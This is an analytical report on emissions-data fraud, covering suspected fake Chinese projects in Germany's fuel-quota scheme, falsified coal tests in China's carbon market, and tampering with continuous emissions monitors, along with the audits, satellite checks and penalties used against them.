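Müller-BBM Cert and Verico SCE audited most of the projects. TÜV Rheinland audited two of the projects that DW considers probably fraudulent. Berlin prosecutors searched all three firms and investigated 17 managers and employees of inspection firms on suspicion of joint commercial fraud. The suspects allegedly deceived agency staff about whether projects existed or qualified for the scheme.

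The firms have not admitted intentional wrongdoing. Verico told DW it had no reason to doubt its auditors' work, and Müller-BBM Cert said it was sure its employees had committed no crime. TÜV Rheinland (2024) announced an internal investigation and promised to punish any misconduct or negligence. In a letter to the agency, industry insiders accused the auditors of colluding with Beijing Karbon, but that is also only an allegation.

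The agency suspended a senior employee responsible for approving the projects, Clean Energy Wire reported. The government told parliament in November 2024 that prosecutors had never investigated any of the agency's staff. By then, the agency had begun three proceedings that could lead to the suspension of individual auditors.

It is unclear whether prosecutors have since charged anyone or a court has ruled on the allegations. On the administrative side, the agency was already unwinding about a third of the 45 suspicious projects in November 2024. By August 2026, Germany had revoked 2.1 million credits from Chinese projects, affecting the oil company ExxonMobil among others, according to *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects*.

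### Who bore the loss

Fuel suppliers had already handed in 6,600,666 of the 6,875,554 certificates released since 2020, or 96%, according to the government's answer in the Bundestag's *Mutmaßlicher Betrug bei Fake-Klimaprojekten in China* (2024).

The law protects a buyer who relied on an official decision in good faith. The government thought authorities would usually have to prove that a supplier had known its certificates were unlawful before they could stop counting them towards its quota. Heinze read the law more strictly, arguing that a supplier that used certificates from a non-existent project had been at least grossly negligent because it should have checked for itself. No court had settled the question by the end of 2024.

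The scheme placed the main liability on the project company. If its certificates were wrong, it had to supply valid replacements or lose a bank guarantee. Until December 2023, the agency based the guarantee on the market value the company stated, with a minimum of €15 a tonne. Most companies stated a much higher value, although a lower one would have reduced their guarantee. The agency raised the minimum to €100 in January 2024. It had to release the guarantee if it found nothing wrong in its review, so there might be no guarantee left to draw on if a fraud was discovered later. As of November 2024, the agency had not drawn on any guarantee.

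Oil companies may have borne some of the losses, since large international companies ran seven of the eight projects in the September 2024 inquiry. Clean Energy Wire's *German environment minister promises better fraud prevention* reports that the agency thought the oil companies were unlikely to have known the projects were fake.

According to the same article, motorists bore the cost of the certificates at the pump. In response to similar complaints, the government said that consumers had paid nothing extra, because suppliers would otherwise have had to pay to meet the quota another way. It also said that taxpayers had lost nothing, because fuel suppliers had financed the projects. Both claims may be true, but if the allegations are right, motorists still paid for emission cuts that did not happen. Producers of biofuel and other alternatives probably also lost sales.

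Germany's official emissions figures did not need correcting, because they include only emissions within the country. Any extra emissions from burning fossil fuel in place of biofuel would already be in those figures. The false reductions affected the climate and compliance with the fuel quota.

### Why several audits missed it

Several layers of checking offer much less protection when each relies on the one before. Suppose four checkers each have a 30% chance of missing a false construction date. If they investigate independently, all four will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). If the last three only read the first one's report, the chance that all four miss it is still 30%. The German system was closer to the second case, because the agency relied on the auditors' reports, the customs office counted certificates, and buyers like Verbio relied on the government's approval.

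The verifier had to visit the site, but came too late to catch this kind of falsehood easily, because a working gas plant looks much the same in 2021 whether it was built in 2019 or 2020. The validator's visit should have been decisive, because it came before construction was supposed to begin. At the Xinjiang site, anyone who went to the right place before September 2020 should have found a finished plant. Either the visit did not take place properly or somebody misreported or misunderstood what was there, and the satellite image does not show which. In January 2024, the agency passed allegations to the environment ministry that included doubts about whether auditors could have visited sites at all during the early pandemic lockdowns.

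Nobody effectively checked the auditors. The scheme automatically recognised firms with a general accreditation for greenhouse gas audits. According to Heinze, the accreditations of Verico and Müller-BBM covered only certain European countries. The agency's procedure for dealing with a bad audit was to complain to Germany's accreditation body, but that body told ZDF that it had not checked the firms' work on UER projects because such projects had never been part of any firm's accreditation.

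The concentration of projects with one consultancy and the same few auditors was another warning sign. Axel Michaelowa, a carbon markets researcher at the University of Zurich, told DW that this combination "should have immediately set off alarm bells". An official reviewing one file at a time could easily miss the pattern, especially since different companies appeared to have submitted the projects.

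Government rules that took effect on June 8, 2024 required separate firms to carry out validation and verification. They also required at least two inspectors to attend each site visit, and at least one to change between visits. These rules made it harder for a single auditor to hide a false report, but project companies still chose and paid the firms, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment changed. The scheme closed to new applications on July 1, 2024.

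## Coal samples and test reports in China's emissions trading system

The suspected frauds in the German scheme concerned when a gas plant was built. In China's own emissions trading system, the environment ministry found that firms had falsified laboratory tests of coal. Coal tests involve no counterfactual and are among the simplest measurements in a carbon market.

The national market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power generation. It included about 2,000 companies that emitted close to 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 40% of the country's total, according to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022).

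### What a coal test is worth

Power plants in the market calculated their carbon dioxide instead of measuring it in the smokestack. For coal, the formula is

emissions = coal burned × carbon content × share of carbon oxidised × 44/12

The plant in the earlier example, which burns a million tonnes of coal with 55% carbon, emits about 2.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a laboratory report puts the carbon content 5% too low, at 52.25%, the plant's reported emissions fall by about 100,000 tonnes. Allowances cost an average of 94.75 yuan in October 2026, according to the Yicai Research Institute (2026), so the false reading would be worth about 9.5 million yuan.

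China's market limits emissions per unit of electricity and sets no fixed total. A plant has to buy allowances if its emissions per unit are above a benchmark (Hou, 2022, *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*). Most plants are close enough to the benchmark that a small error can change whether they appear to be above or below it. Suppose the plant above receives 1.95 million allowances for the electricity it generated. It is 50,000 short, but the false reading gives it 50,000 to sell. A 5% error in its emissions figure has turned a debt of 4.7 million yuan into an asset of the same size.

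### The default value

A plant that did not test its coal had to use the ministry's default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of heat in the coal. The ministry deliberately set it high. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) gives an average of 0.02659, based on coal samples, so the default was 26% above that average.

If the coal in the example has that typical value, then at 55% carbon it would yield about 20.7 gigajoules of heat per tonne. The default would treat it as 69% carbon and raise the plant's calculated emissions from 2.0 to 2.5 million tonnes. *From Local Carbon Emissions Pilots to the National Carbon Emissions Trading Scheme* (Dai and Pollitt, 2024) gives the market's opening price as 52.78 yuan per tonne. At that price, the extra emissions would cost about 28 million yuan.

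A punitive default makes sense because it gives almost every plant a reason to test its coal. If the default equalled the average, plants with dirty coal would skip the test and plants with clean coal would take it, the same adverse selection that affected the forest schemes. A high default also lets a plant benefit from choosing better coal. Si, Song and Si (2026), in *不同煤种单位热值碳含量差异及其在煤电企业掺配降碳中的应用研究*, measured the types of coal delivered to a power company in Henan province. Average carbon content ranged from 0.02646 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule for a good long-flame coal to 0.03018 for a cheap, high-ash coal. Blending these coals differently can reduce real emissions, but the reduction would be recorded only if the plant tested its coal.

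The same gap of 28 million yuan also gives plants a reason to fake test reports. The temptation was especially strong in the first compliance period, when plants had to account in 2021 for emissions from 2019 and 2020. Some had not kept their monthly coal samples from those years and could no longer test the coal they had burned, so they could either accept the default or fabricate test results.

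A false coal test can produce a more accurate emissions figure than the default value. If true emissions are 2.0 million tonnes, a forged report that results in a figure of 1.9 million is 5% too low, whereas the default is 26% too high. However, a forger who has no sample can choose any figure, so the number of false reports cannot be used to calculate how many tonnes of emissions went unreported.

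The policy briefing *cracking down on carbon cowboys* reports that falsification at a power plant in Inner Mongolia lowered its reported emissions by about 2 million tonnes, worth 100 million yuan. A 5% misreading would lower emissions by that much only at a plant that emitted 40 million tonnes. Escaping the default seems a more likely explanation, because it would produce the same reduction at a typical plant that emitted about 7.6 million tonnes over the two years.

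### Thirty-one inspection teams and four firms

From October to December 2021, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment sent 31 teams to check the plants' reports. The teams took and tested coal samples and compared the reports with other records, according to Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data*. On March 14, 2022, the ministry published findings against four firms that worked on emissions data.

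News reports often described all four firms as auditors and didn't separate the accusations against each one. Reuters corrected its story to fix one firm's name and clarify that not every charge applied to every firm. The table is based on S&P Global (2022), the fullest account in English, with some details from Hou.

| Firm | Work | Ministry's main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongtan Nengtou | Consulting for plants | Altered and forged coal test reports, and advised plants to prepare fake samples |
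| Liaoning Dongmei | Laboratory testing | Put false dates on test reports and was suspected of fabricating reports |
| SinoCarbon | Verification | Reports signed by people who had not done the checking; ignored falsified tests and obvious errors |
| Qingdao Xinuo | Verification | Skipped key documents on site visits; claimed to have checked coal records that did not exist |

The most serious findings concern Zhongtan Nengtou. The ministry said that the firm knew some clients had no coal samples from 2019 and 2020 and told them to prepare fake ones. In its contracts, the firm promised to turn a plant's allowance losses into profits. Some of its projects had several sets of production data and coal reports with different values. It misreported the coal's carbon content, the amount burned and the heat supplied. Plants also receive allowances for the heat they supply, so a plant can gain by overstating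 it.

Liaoning Dongmei tested coal that plants had sent in a single batch, then issued a separate report for each month with false sampling and testing dates. Even if the carbon readings were accurate for the coal the laboratory received, they would not be evidence of what a plant burned in any particular month.

SinoCarbon replied on the same day, saying that quarantine rules had affected its work and led to negligence, and that companies had deceived it with falsified documents. It supported the ministry's crackdown and promised to correct its procedures. Quarantine is a reasonable explanation for a missed site visit, but a weaker one for a signature by somebody who did not take part or for calculation errors that were visible on paper. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because SinoCarbon had helped the ministry design the carbon market. The other three firms did not respond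 to S&P Global.

These were administrative findings, and the ministry asked provincial authorities to investigate further. If the findings are accurate, Zhongtan Nengtou and Liaoning Dongmei falsified evidence. SinoCarbon may have been negligent, though the ministry said it "turned a blind eye", which implies that its staff noticed the problems. Qingdao Xinuo would have made a false claim by saying it had seen records that did not exist, regardless of who tampered with the coal data.

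The view that auditors are lax mainly because the companies they audit pay them does not easily explain the two verifiers' failures. Under China's rules, provincial governments choose and pay the verifiers. The rules also bar verifiers from advising the plants they check, sharing managers with those plants or trading allowances, as the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (2022) explains in *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读*. A verifier with no reason to please the plant may still do as little work as possible if nobody repeats its checks.

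Zhang Xiliang, who led the technical committee that designed the market, argued that many data problems came from inexperience, as early problems had in Europe and California, and that firms using loopholes in the rules on coal were not committing fraud. According to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*, the ministry listed poor knowledge of the rules and badly organised management among the causes. These explanations may well account for most of the errors in the market, but they do not account for a contract that promised profits or a test report with an altered date.

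### When cheating pays

Penalties in 2022 were small. Lawyers cited in *cracking down on carbon cowboys* put the fine for a plant that forged data at 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, and the law set no penalties for fraud by outside agencies. The plant in Inner Mongolia had to pay for its missing allowances but received no further punishment. Anhui province fined one of its 69 companies 20,000 yuan, enough to buy about 380 allowances at the opening price.

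Suppose a plant that is caught has to hand in the missing allowances and pay a fine. Cheating then pays on average unless the chance of being caught is higher than

gain ÷ (gain + fine)

A plant that hides 100,000 tonnes of emissions gains about 5.3 million yuan at the opening price. If the fine is 30,000 yuan, the authorities would have to catch more than 99.4% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable.

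*Empirical and economic insights into the enforcement of China's national emissions trading* (2026), an independent study of the first period, reaches a similar conclusion after examining 141 published penalty decisions. The authorities almost always punished the violations they documented, but the penalties were low and mostly unrelated to the size of the shortfall. Even under optimistic assumptions about detection, the expected benefit of non-compliance exceeded the expected penalty in every case. The study also finds more non-compliance among individual companies than the official compliance rate of 99.5% suggests. That rate is based on tonnes, so a few large, compliant plants can outweigh many small ones that fall short.

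The law has since become stricter. In August 2023, China's highest court and top prosecutors issued an interpretation that allows criminal charges against agencies that falsify carbon data, according to CGTN's *China's carbon market forbids data fraud, says official*. The State Council, China's cabinet, then issued a regulation, *碳排放权交易管理暂行条例* (2024), which took effect on May 1, 2024. The ministry had complained that the existing rules made it hard to ensure data quality and punish illegal acts, according to Xue's *China strengthens state control on carbon emissions trading*.

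Under the regulation, a plant that falsifies its emissions report loses its illegal gains and pays a fine of five to ten times their value. If the gains are below 500,000 yuan, or there are none, the fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan. The size of the penalty depends on whether the authorities count allowances that a plant avoided buying as an illegal gain.

| Penalty for hiding 100,000 tonnes | Value of the tonnes, million yuan | Fine, million yuan | Chance of detection needed to deter |
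|---|---|---|---|
| Highest typical fine in 2022 | 5.3 | 0.03 | 99.4% |
| 2024 rules, avoided purchases not counted | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |
| 2024 rules, five times the gain | 9.5 | 47 | 17% |
| 2024 rules, ten times the gain | 9.5 | 95 | 9% |

The first row uses the opening price and the others use the October 2026 price. A modest programme of surprise inspections could be enough under the stricter reading, but under the lenient one the higher allowance price cancels much of the benefit of the larger fine.

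In August 2026, the State Council also changed the penalty for plants that do not hand in enough allowances. They now pay 1 to 5 million yuan at first, and five to ten times the market value of the missing allowances only if they also miss a second deadline. The 2024 text applied the multiple from the start, so the initial penalty is now higher for small shortfalls and lower for large ones, although the Yicai Research Institute describes the change as tougher. A plant that is a million tonnes short, worth about 95 million yuan, now faces the same initial range as one that is a thousand tonnes short, which brings back some of the disproportion that the enforcement study criticised.

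### Monthly uploads and cross-checks

The ministry changed the evidence it requires as well as the penalties. Since April 2022, power plants have had to upload their fuel and production data, with supporting records, within 40 days of the end of each month, which makes it much harder to invent two years of samples afterwards. An accredited laboratory must test the coal, and its report must also give the heat content, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture of the same sample.

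Officials can use the extra measurements to check whether the results are consistent. Si and colleagues found that carbon content rises roughly in line with heat content. If a forger lowers the carbon content in the example from 55% to 52.25% and leaves the heat content at 20.7 gigajoules, the ratio falls from 0.0266 to 0.0253 tonnes per gigajoule. That is below the average for every type of coal in their study, which gives an official a reason to question the results.

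The check is less useful if the plant really burns the cheap, high-ash coal. The plant could report the ratio of the best coal, which is 12% lower, without looking unusual. It could also send the laboratory a sample of better coal. The measurements would then agree with each other because they would all be accurate for that sample, and only somebody who controlled the sampling could discover the swap. Some market participants therefore prefer smokestack monitors, which don't need coal samples but can also be manipulated.

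The ministry also reduced the default in 2022, from 0.03356 to 0.03085 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. This cut the penalty for a plant with typical coal from 26% to 16%, which also reduced the reward for a false test. But the new default is only 2% above the average for the dirtiest coal that Si and colleagues measured, so a plant that burns such coal now has little to gain from an honest test.

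The environment bureau of Chongqing, a large municipality in southwestern China, reviewed the monthly submissions for 2024 in its *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*. The notice covers 32 companies, which would have made 384 submissions that year. District officials, who check the form of the submissions, found 65 problems. The city's technical reviewers found 286 and sent submissions back 203 times, including 14 times each for two companies. Most problems were missing documents or documents that did not support the reported figure, which could be due to carelessness. The reviewers did read the evidence, and they found these problems during the reporting process rather than years later.

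### False test reports in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent enforcement concerns ordinary pollution tests. Laboratories in these cases used some of the same methods that the ministry had found in the coal market, but the cases do not show how common false coal tests are today.

*重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (Phoenix News, 2026) describes a Chongqing company that issued 167 false monitoring reports between 2021 and 2023, for which three people received criminal sentences. The company's staff had visited every site, so prosecutors had to decide whether the reports were false or just sloppy. They treated swapped and diluted samples as plain falsification. They also decided that a false sampling time made a report false, because the result didn't show the factory's emissions at the stated time. The same reasoning would apply to a batch of coal tests with invented monthly dates.

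The company earned about 640,000 yuan from the reports, or roughly 3,800 yuan each. If coal tests cost a similar amount, a year of monthly reports would cost a plant less than 50,000 yuan and could save it millions. A dishonest client could therefore afford to reimburse a laboratory for a fine based on its fee, but would find it harder to compensate for the threat of prison.

Anhui officials published five enforcement cases in November 2026, including a laboratory that allegedly issued 154 false reports, some after it had closed. Another laboratory's records showed two people collecting air samples at four points within one minute, and repeating this three times (Phoenix News's *安徽省生态环境厅发布2026年第二批生态环境执法典型案例* (2026)). Such falsehoods are easy to catch by reading the original records. Two months earlier, the ministry, the police, the market regulator and the top judicial authorities had jointly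 issued a notice on punishing data fraud by environmental technical service firms (Gao's *五部门印发通知严惩生态环境技术服务机构弄虚作假* (2026)).

### Steel, cement and aluminium

The data problems also slowed the market's expansion to other industries. Officials had hoped to add two or three in 2022. Dai and Pollitt, who interviewed 22 experts in 2023, name insufficient data quality and complex accounting as obstacles to expansion.

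Steel, cement and aluminium producers met their first obligations at the end of 2025. For that round, each company received allowances equal to its verified 2024 emissions, according to the market review *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026). A company could not gain allowances by reporting a low figure, because its allocation would have fallen by the same amount. Companies and officials therefore had a year to practise with little reason to understate emissions.

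That protection ends with the accounts for later years, when companies can be short of allowances. The 2027 list has 3,746 companies, of which 2,500 are in power generation, 917 in cement, 229 in steel and 100 in aluminium, according to National Business Daily's *全国碳市场2027年度重点排放单位名录公布 共纳入3746家* (2026). The government has also told petrochemical, chemical, flat glass, copper, paper and aviation companies to report their 2025 emissions, a step towards including them (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 19 February 2026*, 2026).

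Checking these industries is likely to be harder than checking power plants. A cement works releases carbon dioxide from heated limestone as well as from fuel, so its report depends on data about materials other than coal. Companies also have more incentive to cheat. At October's price, each unreported tonne of emissions is worth 80% more than when the market opened, and a new allocation plan lowers the benchmarks for power plants, which will leave more of them short of allowances.

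## Continuous emissions monitors and the satellite check on them

The accuracy of a coal test depends on the sample sent to the laboratory. A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) instead uses a set of instruments to automatically measure and record the pollutants leaving a plant's smokestack. US coal plants have used these systems for emissions trading since the 1990s.

Most of the evidence on whether people tamper with monitors concerns sulphur dioxide and dust. Governments have limited those pollutants for longer than carbon dioxide, and satellites can detect changes in sulphur dioxide near a plant more easily than changes in carbon dioxide. The evidence still matters for carbon markets because a plant may use the same flow meter, data system and maintenance contractor to monitor carbon dioxide as it does for the other pollutants.

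### From the stack to the regulator

A CEMS calculates emissions from the concentration of a pollutant and the volume of gas going up the stack:

emissions per hour = concentration × gas flow

Suppose a coal plant releases 1 million cubic metres of gas an hour, 12% of it carbon dioxide. A cubic metre of carbon dioxide weighs about 1.96 kilograms, so the plant emits about 235 tonnes an hour, or 2.06 million tonnes in a year of continuous operation. A flow meter that reads 5% too low would leave about 100,000 tonnes a year unreported, as much as the false coal test did in the earlier example.

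The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes continuous emissions monitors in its *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009). Some systems draw gas out of the stack to an analyser in a nearby shelter, and others measure it inside the stack, for example with a beam of light. They take a reading at least every 15 minutes. A computer converts the readings into hourly averages and calculates emissions, and the plant sends the hourly data to the EPA every quarter. A named representative of the company is responsible for the accuracy of the data.

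US plants also have to test their monitors regularly:

- Every day, the plant checks the analyser against a known reference, such as a gas of known concentration.
- Every quarter, it checks the gas analysers at several known concentrations, because an analyser can be accurate at one level and wrong at another.
- Once or twice a year, testers measure the stack gas with separate reference equipment while the CEMS is running, and compare the results.

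EPA (2023) also lists leak checks and tests of whether the gas flow fits the plant's output. The agency does its own audits as well.

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) records readings automatically, so a forger would have to make up thousands of consistent hourly values. But people still install the instruments, choose their settings, label the readings and decide which stacks to monitor. Even an accurate analyser will produce a false figure if somebody interferes with the gas that reaches it.

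### Before and after automation

South Korea let factories measure their own air pollution or hire a firm to do it, and the factories then sent the results to the local government. In 2019 the environment ministry announced that 235 companies had manipulated their data since 2015. Gao Yun's *Samsung, LG investigated as 'Hazegate' scandal festers in South Korea* reports that some had colluded with measuring firms to falsify over 13,000 test results. The scandal centred on the Yeosu industrial complex, where manufacturers and a measuring agency had falsified emissions figures, according to Asia Business Daily.

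Prosecutors pursued six companies, including LG Chem, Hanwha Chemical and Lotte Chemical. LG Chem apologised and promised to shut the facility involved. Samsung, which was under investigation, said it had never asked its measuring firm to change a figure. ChemSec, a non-profit that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, reports in *LG Chem 2022 Controversies* (2022) that LG Chem colluded with four measuring agencies. Its *Hanwha Solutions 2022 Controversies* (2022) reports that false results spared Hanwha fines for sulphur oxides.

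South Korean auditors examined 27,363 records from five measuring agencies registered with one city and found that 14,511 (53%) were false, Asia Business Daily reports. The auditors said regular inspections had continued without any system for verifying the records.

After the 2019 scandal, the environment ministry planned to install real-time stack instruments at more than 2,000 enterprises, but falsification continued. Asia Business Daily's *Punishment for Unrecorded Pollutants Reduced* describes later cases, including one in which executives and employees at a Hyundai Motor plant received suspended prison sentences for falsifying records of phenol and other hazardous substances.

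China's public air monitors are a better test of what automation changes. Local officials were suspected of tampering with the readings, so the central government automated the monitors, on different days in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after automation. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, although there was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a monitor was automated.

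The increase averaged 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The American Economic Association's summary reports increases in more than 70% of cities, 33 of them statistically significant, which suggests that manipulation was widespread. Differences between the old and new instruments could explain some of the increase, but if they were the main cause, readings should have risen by similar amounts almost everywhere.

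Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held up when they changed the weather data and the statistical model. They also found no jump in satellite measurements of haze in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it, so the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

### Coal plants in four provinces, seen from space

Governments run city air monitors, but a power plant runs its own continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) and is penalized for any breach the system records. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared plants' CEMS readings with satellite data.

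From the end of 2013, 14,410 Chinese firms had to upload hourly stack readings to public websites. On July 1, 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of stack gas in most places, and to 50 in the more polluted and densely populated "key regions". Karplus and colleagues collected readings from 256 plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai between November 2013 and July 2016. Across all 256 plants, reported sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 13.9% after the deadline.

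For an independent measure, the team used a NASA satellite instrument that estimates the total sulphur dioxide in the column of air below it. They averaged its readings within 35 kilometres of each plant. Sulphur dioxide does not last long in the air, so most of what the instrument detects there should come from nearby. To limit the influence of other power plants, the team kept only 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within that radius. They estimated how much each measure changed at the deadline, allowing for the season and for differences between plants and years. For the satellite data, they also allowed for the weather and missing observations.

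| New limit, milligrams per cubic metre | Change in reported concentration | Change in satellite measure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (milder) | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| 50 (strictest) | −51% | +0.4%, statistically no change |

These figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls. In ordinary percentages, reported concentrations fell by about 28% under the milder limit and 40% under the strictest, and the satellite measure fell by about 19% under the milder limit.

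Under the milder limit, satellite measurements also showed that emissions had fallen, though by less than the plants reported. Other sources in the circle probably explain much of the gap. Among plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, both measures fell by about 27%. Under the strictest limit, plants reported a larger cut, and the satellite should have detected some of it. If it had detected the same share as elsewhere, its measure would have fallen by about 33% on the table's scale.

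Karplus and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. Emissions from nearby factories might have risen and hidden the power plants' cuts, but the factories' own monitors showed no significant change. Leaving out the winter months, when heating boilers run, did not change the results. The team also repeated the analysis with a false deadline of July 2015 and found no comparable fall in either measure.

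One innocent explanation is harder to rule out. A plant with monitors on only some of its boilers could have shifted production to the others. Every reading would then be accurate, while the plant's total emissions stayed the same. This would still be a problem for a carbon market, because the reported total would be too low.

The sample under the strictest limit is also small. It contains 190 monthly observations, probably from only about seven plants, compared with 711 observations under the milder limit. The 95% interval for the satellite measure includes a fall of up to about 18%, and the interval for the reported fall runs from 4% to 62%. With so few plants, even these intervals may be too narrow. The comparison gives regulators good reason to inspect the plants, but it does not prove that any of them misreported emissions.

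Gaps in the data add to the suspicion. Plants sometimes stopped reporting, for 19 days on average, saying that their pollution controls were not working properly. After the gaps, plants in the strict regions reported much better compliance, while plants elsewhere reported little change. Repairs would produce the same pattern, but they should also have lowered the satellite readings. Plants also had a motive to falsify data, because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

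If plants did falsify their readings, they did not do so enough to show full compliance. In the strict regions, plants reported meeting the limit in 100% of hours before the deadline but only about half afterwards. Their average reported concentration, 64.9 milligrams, was still above the limit of 50. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal. Some plants may have reported honestly while others understated their emissions, or a plant may have understated its emissions but still reported more than 50.

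A carbon price would change the incentive slightly, because every hidden tonne saves money in a carbon market, whereas a plant safely below a concentration limit gains nothing from a lower reading. But carbon dioxide is easier to cross-check than sulphur dioxide. Nearly all the carbon in coal leaves the stack as carbon dioxide, so an official can compare the CEMS total with the coal a plant bought. That comparison does not work for sulphur dioxide, because a scrubber can remove most of it, and the amount removed depends on how well the scrubber runs.

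### Contracts for the monitoring firms

Manipulation of China's public air monitors continued after they were automated. City governments still ran the stations, and the environment ministry reported that some tampered with conditions around the sensors. In 2016 the central government therefore selected and paid six private firms to take over the operation of nearly 1,500 stations.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, the probability that a city awarded other business to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, the monitors' pollution readings fell, but satellite measures did not change. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which depended partly on environmental results. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities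 with these contracts, collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in pollution.

In *Discussion of* (Yang, 2026), an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus questions how much of this was collusion. A city might hire the firm simply because it was already working there. The satellite data also have a resolution of about 10 kilometres. If officials moved pollution from the streets around a station to a district 5 kilometres away, the station would accurately record cleaner air and the satellite would detect no change.

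These objections to the estimate are reasonable, but collusion did happen in at least one city. In Linfen, in Shanxi province, interference with the monitors cut readings by 30% to 50%, by Yang's account. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, and a former director was sentenced to two years in prison. Yang argues that the reform still helped, because officials who could once tamper with readings for free now had to award real contracts.

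### Recent enforcement cases

In 2026, Chinese police and environmental officials published several cases involving automatic monitors. The largest concerns dust monitors at building sites, docks and concrete plants in Shanghai. Starting in 2021, staff at nine firms that made or maintained the monitors allegedly worked with certifiers to change the settings on more than 2,500 of them. Police arrested 19 suspects and sent 11 of them to prosecutors, according to Legal Daily's *公安部公布4起破坏环境资源犯罪典型案例* (2026). A maintenance firm can look after hundreds of instruments, so collusion by its staff can distort far more data than one dishonest factory could.

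Instruments at a brickmaker in Xinyu, Jiangxi province, recorded pollution above the limit, but the company had labelled those hours as a shutdown with the kiln's fire banked. Officials noticed that the oxygen, temperature and gas flow readings did not fit that label. Production records and security cameras then showed that the kiln had been making bricks, according to Xinyu's environment bureau, which referred the case to the police. Phoenix News reports that investigators of the 167 false reports in Chongqing likewise compared the claimed sampling times with records from motorway checkpoints and factory gates. Both checks relied on records that the falsifiers had not thought to change or could not reach.

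A case in Zibo, in Shandong province, looks more like an error. Inspectors recalculated three readings from a chemical company's boiler and found that its monitor had understated nitrogen oxides by 90%. The penalty decision, reproduced in Bandao's *在线监测数据失真 淄博临淄聚发化工有限公司被淄博市生态环境局罚款 2 万元* (2026), attributes this to a reference oxygen level of 12% instead of 3.5%. That mistake would lower the readings by only about 49%. But the decision also lists a photograph showing an excess-air correction factor of 12. The correct factor at 3.5% oxygen is 21/(21 − 3.5), or 1.2, so a missing decimal point would account for the whole 90%.

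The Zibo bureau fined the company 20,000 yuan, the legal minimum, for distorted data and did not accuse it of falsification. The company's maintenance contractor had made routine comparisons without checking the settings. An honest mistake of this size that lowers the reading can therefore go uncorrected for as long as deliberate falsification, because nobody at the plant has a reason to complain.

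Regulators can also use a company's monitoring data as evidence against it. In 2025, a carbon products company in Fushun, Liaoning province, recorded 76.98 tonnes of sulphur dioxide on its own instruments, although its permit allowed 24.4 tonnes. Fushun's environment bureau penalised the company in 2026, using those readings as its main evidence.

Chinese law on tampering is stricter than it was in 2014. Since March 30, 2026, the country's highest court and top prosecutors have applied a wider criminal rule on falsified automatic monitoring data. It covers individuals as well as companies, and adds dust and several other pollutants to sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The rule does not name carbon dioxide, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the separate penalties for false carbon data.

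### What a silent monitor costs in the United States

A plant can also keep an hour of high emissions out of its record by not measuring it. US emissions trading rules discourage this by requiring plants to fill every gap with a substitute value, which becomes less favourable to the plant as more data go missing. The table gives the rules for carbon dioxide concentration, from *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations.

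| Share of the past year's operating hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
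| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit |

A 19-day gap, the average in the Chinese data, would by itself reduce the valid share from 100% to 94.8% at a plant that runs all year. The plant would then have to report unusually high values for any later gap of more than 8 hours.

For carbon dioxide, a missing flow reading can inflate reported emissions more than a missing concentration reading, because the concentration varies little while the flow depends on how hard the plant is running. Suppose the plant in the earlier example runs at half power and emits 118 tonnes an hour. If its flow meter has been down for more than 20% of the year, the plant must report its maximum potential flow. If that is 1.1 million cubic metres an hour, it would report about 259 tonnes an hour, more than twice its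 real emissions.

In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in northeastern states, the plant would need allowances for the extra tonnes, so it has good reason to repair its monitor quickly or keep a certified backup. The substitute values resemble China's high default for untested coal in this respect, but they start low and become punitive only gradually, so a plant has less reason to forge data after a brief, genuine failure.

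The rules are lenient about short gaps. A plant with 95% valid data can be missing 438 hours a year, and a brief surge in emissions during a gap may not show up in the readings before and after it. A scrubber failure could cause such a surge in sulphur dioxide. The risk is smaller for carbon dioxide, which rises and falls with the amount of fuel burned.

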